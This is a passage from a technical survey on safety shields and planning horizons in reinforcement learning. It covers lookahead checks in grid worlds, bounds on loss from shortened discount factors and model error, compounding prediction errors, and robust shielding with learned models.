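By the sixth step the obstacle could be anywhere, so no fixed sequence of six actions passes the check, not even standing still. If the obstacle starts in a corner, its possible positions spread more slowly and cover only 10 cells after three steps.

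A longer check can therefore leave the agent worse off. Suppose the obstacle is in the centre of this grid, and the agent and its goal are in opposite corners. The shield checks the next few steps of the agent's route and stops it if the obstacle could be in the way at any of them. With a lookahead of two steps, the agent can follow the edge of the grid to the goal, as long as the obstacle stays in the centre. With a lookahead of three, every shortest route fails the check at the start, because the third step brings the agent within three moves of the centre. The agent then waits in its corner forever, even if the obstacle never moves.

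The longer check adds no safety over a one-step check here, provided that the fallback is to dodge and not to stop. On an otherwise empty grid, an agent that sees the obstacle before each move can always dodge it. If the obstacle is in a neighbouring cell, the agent can move to any other neighbouring cell, each of which is two moves from the obstacle.

The three-step check is so strict because it tests a fixed route, as if the agent couldn't change course when the obstacle moves. The backward computation of Alshiekh and colleagues avoids this problem because the agent in its game can respond to each of the obstacle's moves.

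### What limits a verified horizon

Jin and colleagues write that "engineering constraints" commonly set an upper limit on N, but they don't name any. Sensor range is an obvious one. A car travelling at 20 m/s with sensors that reach 60 m ahead gets to the edge of that range in 3 seconds. An oncoming car travelling at the same speed just beyond that edge could meet it in 1.5 seconds. The shield's predictions for later moments depend on assumptions about things the sensors can't detect.

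The model of the machine and its surroundings may also be valid only for a short time or in certain conditions, such as on a dry road. The check itself takes time, even when the search does not grow exponentially. If the check takes one step longer, the obstacle can move one more step, and the shield has to allow for a larger diamond of possible positions.

Replanning solves part of the problem. After each step the agent sees where the obstacle has gone, so the diamond shrinks to a single cell before it grows again. In the gate test of Jin and colleagues, a fresh observation let the agent turn back to the open gate and reach the goal in 9 steps, while the retrained agent took 13. But fresh observations don't get the waiting agent out of its corner, because it sees the same thing every time.

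Replanning also can't shorten the lookahead a machine needs in order to stop. The vehicle with a top speed of 4 needs four steps, and in that time an obstacle could reach any of 41 cells. With a top speed of 2, it needs two steps, and the obstacle could reach only 13 cells. If a shield has to check further ahead than it can usefully predict, the machine's designer may have to lower its top speed.

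Designers can lose less reward by giving the planner and the shield separate horizons, as Banerjee and colleagues do. The planner can then compare rewards over a longer period than the shield checks, using the obstacle's most likely movements instead of all possible ones.

### Planning with a model learned from data

How far ahead such a planner should look depends on how accurate its model is. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate a model from data and then plan as if it were exact. The task's discount factor, γ_eval, defines the long-run return used to judge the agent. The planner may use a smaller one, γ, which shortens its effective horizon to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

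Compared with the best policy, the planner's policy loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

from any starting state, with probability at least 1 − δ. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The agent knows the rewards and has n samples of what happens after each action in each state.

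The first term bounds the loss from neglecting distant rewards, which remains even if the agent's model is perfect. It equals R_max times the difference between 1/(1 − γ_eval) and 1/(1 − γ), which is the most that the neglected part of the rewards can add up to. The term grows as the horizon shortens and is zero when γ equals γ_eval.

The second term is the loss due to errors in the model. Four times as much data halves it. A shorter horizon also shrinks it, partly through the factor (1 − γ)² and partly through Π_{R,γ}, the set of policies that could be optimal for these rewards under some dynamics. With γ = 0, this set usually contains a single policy, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ approaches 1, the set grows to at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more policies to choose from, the planner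 is more likely to pick one that looks best only because of a mistake in the model. This is overfitting, like fitting a complicated curve to a few points.

### How loose the bound is

With γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can earn more than 100. For a planner with γ = 0.9, the first term of the bound is 100 − 10 = 90, so even with unlimited data the bound allows the planner to lose 90 percent of the highest possible return. The table adds the second term for 10 states and 2 actions, with δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies counted as candidates.

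| Samples of each action in each state | Bound for γ = 0.9 | Bound for γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 142 | 5,218 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 522 |
| 1,000,000 | 91 | 52 |

Any figure above 100 is uninformative, because no policy can lose more than that. The bound correctly shows that more data favours a longer horizon, but an engineer couldn't use it to choose a specific horizon.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated the bound for random environments of this size. They found that the bound is smallest at the full discount factor only above 900,000 samples, which roughly agrees with the formula. They also report that it is smallest at γ = 0 below 50,000 samples, but the formula gives a threshold of roughly 100.

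The first term is so large because it allows for the worst possible environment. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of the rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

### Experiments in which an intermediate horizon did best

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. For each, they recorded between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random actions, estimated a model from them, and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They repeated this with 1,000 datasets of each size.

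In a typical environment, the loss was high at both ends of the range of discount factors and lowest in between. On average, the best discount factor lay between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. The same trend held in almost all individual environments. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result.

Fifty trajectories of ten steps provide about 25 samples of each action in each state. With so few samples, the bound is smallest at γ = 0, where the planner ignores the future, but the horizons that worked best were longer.

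In another test, the planner had an accurate model but could explore only part of it. The task was RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot uses an unreliable sensor to look for valuable rocks on a map. Before each move, the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories up to a fixed depth. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. A deeper search gives less reliable estimates when the number of trajectories is fixed.

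Designers can use existing data to look for a suitable horizon. Jiang and colleagues split each dataset into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and evaluated the plan with a model built from the third. This method came close to the best fixed discount factor at every dataset size. With very little data, it can favour short-sighted policies, because a model built from a few samples makes the environment look more predictable than it is.

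Knowledge from earlier tasks can also justify a longer horizon. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) mixed each new model with the average model of a family of related tasks. As they gave that average more weight, the best horizon grew longer and the loss shrank.

A planner can also guard against errors in its model without shortening its horizon. Arumugam and colleagues had the planner assume it would act at random a fraction ε of the time. Plans that need many exact steps then score badly, so the planner has less opportunity to exploit errors. The results almost mirrored those from reducing the discount factor, with intermediate values of ε doing best.

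This method may be better suited to detours. Suppose the robot at the dock plans with ε = 0.1, and a random action sends it back to the dock half the time. The detour still scores 3.66, compared with 0 for the dock. If the designer instead lowers γ below 0.58, the robot gives up the detour.

### How small errors add up

A planner feeds each prediction back into its model to get the next one. Suppose the model's prediction for every one-metre move is off by 2 cm, always in the same direction. After ten moves, the predicted position is off by 20 cm. After a hundred, it is off by 2 m, which may place it on the wrong side of a wall.

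Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how much such errors can distort a plan's score. For a plan of H steps, the score is wrong by at most

$$K \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}[W(s_t)].$$

W(s_t) measures how far the predicted next state is from the real one, and K is the most the estimated value can change per unit of distance between states. If W is the same everywhere and γ = 0.99, the limit for ten steps is about 9.6 times the limit for one step, and the limit for fifty steps is about 40 times. Discounting therefore does little to reduce the errors over these horizons. K can be very large near a cliff or a doorway, where a small shift in position greatly changes what follows.

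A model is often accurate in some states and poor in others, so Xiao and colleagues let the horizon vary from state to state. Their agent learns to predict the accumulated model error for each horizon, much as it would learn to predict reward. It then averages the value estimates from several horizons, giving less weight to those with larger expected errors.

They illustrate this with a maze of four rooms and a model that is perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. With a fixed horizon, the learning process diverged. The adaptive agent used long horizons where the model was accurate and short ones where it was wrong, and it learned faster than an agent without a model. It used the model only to improve its value estimates during training, so the experiment doesn't directly test planning at run time.

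### More accurate models that planned worse

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that choosing a model by how well it predicts the next step can go badly wrong. He reproduced LeWorldModel, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next from camera images. In a simulated arena with two rooms joined by a door, a planner uses the model to steer a point to a goal, the position that a recorded trajectory reached 25 or 100 time steps later.

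Singh compared the developers' released model with two of his own, one trained before and one after he corrected several errors in his data processing. The table gives results over 50 episodes. A one-step error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps | Average final distance from far goals after 50 steps |
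|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 |
| Developers' model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 |

Better predictions led to better plans for near goals, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin for far goals. With the two more accurate models, the agent tended to overshoot far goals, and after 50 steps it was further from the goal on average than an agent acting at random. The planning agent still reached some of the far goals, while the random agent reached none in 50 steps and 2 percent in 150 steps.

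The planner always looked five blocks of five steps ahead, and only the goal moved further away, so this result is not evidence that a longer planning horizon made things worse. When a plan was too short to reach the goal, the planner scored it by how close the predicted final state was to the goal. This crude substitute for a value estimate may have caused part of the failure.

Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to choose extreme actions, but he didn't test this. The two models that overshot also took three past images as input, while the early model took only one, so the number of images could explain the difference. He trained each model only once. Whatever caused the overshooting, the result is a good reason to test a model by planning with it over the distances that matter.

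### Adding a shield

None of these experiments on planning with imperfect models included a shield. Oh and colleagues showed that an environment combined with a shield that follows fixed rules is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the bound of Jiang and colleagues still applies with such a shield. The loss is then measured against the best policy under the shield.

The best discount factors from the experiments are less likely to carry over. In the random environments, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so an action has little influence on where the agent will be a few steps later. But if a shield stops an agent in front of an obstacle, the agent may need to take many steps in the right order before it earns any reward. With γ = 0.5, which was about right in the random environments, the robot would stay at its dock even if its model were perfect.

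Errors in the planner's model reduce a shielded agent's reward but not its safety, as long as the shield checks actions with a reliable model of its own. If the shield also has to learn its model, the designer has to trade safety against reward. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimated a range for each transition probability and built a shield that stays safe under the worst values in those ranges. With few samples, the ranges were wide and the shield was so cautious that the agent earned little reward. In a slippery version of Pacman, they couldn't build a shield until they had enough data. With up to 20,000 samples per action and state, rewards came close to those under a shield that knew the true probabilities. A shield that used the best estimates without any margin often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate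 samples it frequently missed the required level of safety.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a limit on the reward lost under such a shield. They consider a policy that behaves optimally for T steps and then switches to a very cautious one. If the shield's own risk estimates are exact, the loss, as a fraction of the largest possible difference in return, is at most

$$\gamma^T + \frac{T\eta}{\kappa + T\eta}.$$

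Here η is the largest error in the learned one-step probabilities, and κ is the margin by which the cautious policy stays within the permitted risk. As T grows, the first part falls because the switch comes later, while the second part rises because model errors build up over more steps.

With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the best T is 27 steps and the limit is 27 percent. Reducing the model error to a tenth of its value raises the best T to 45 steps and lowers the limit to about 5 percent. T appears only in the proof and isn't a setting of the shield or the planner, so a designer can't use these figures to decide how far ahead a shielded agent should plan.
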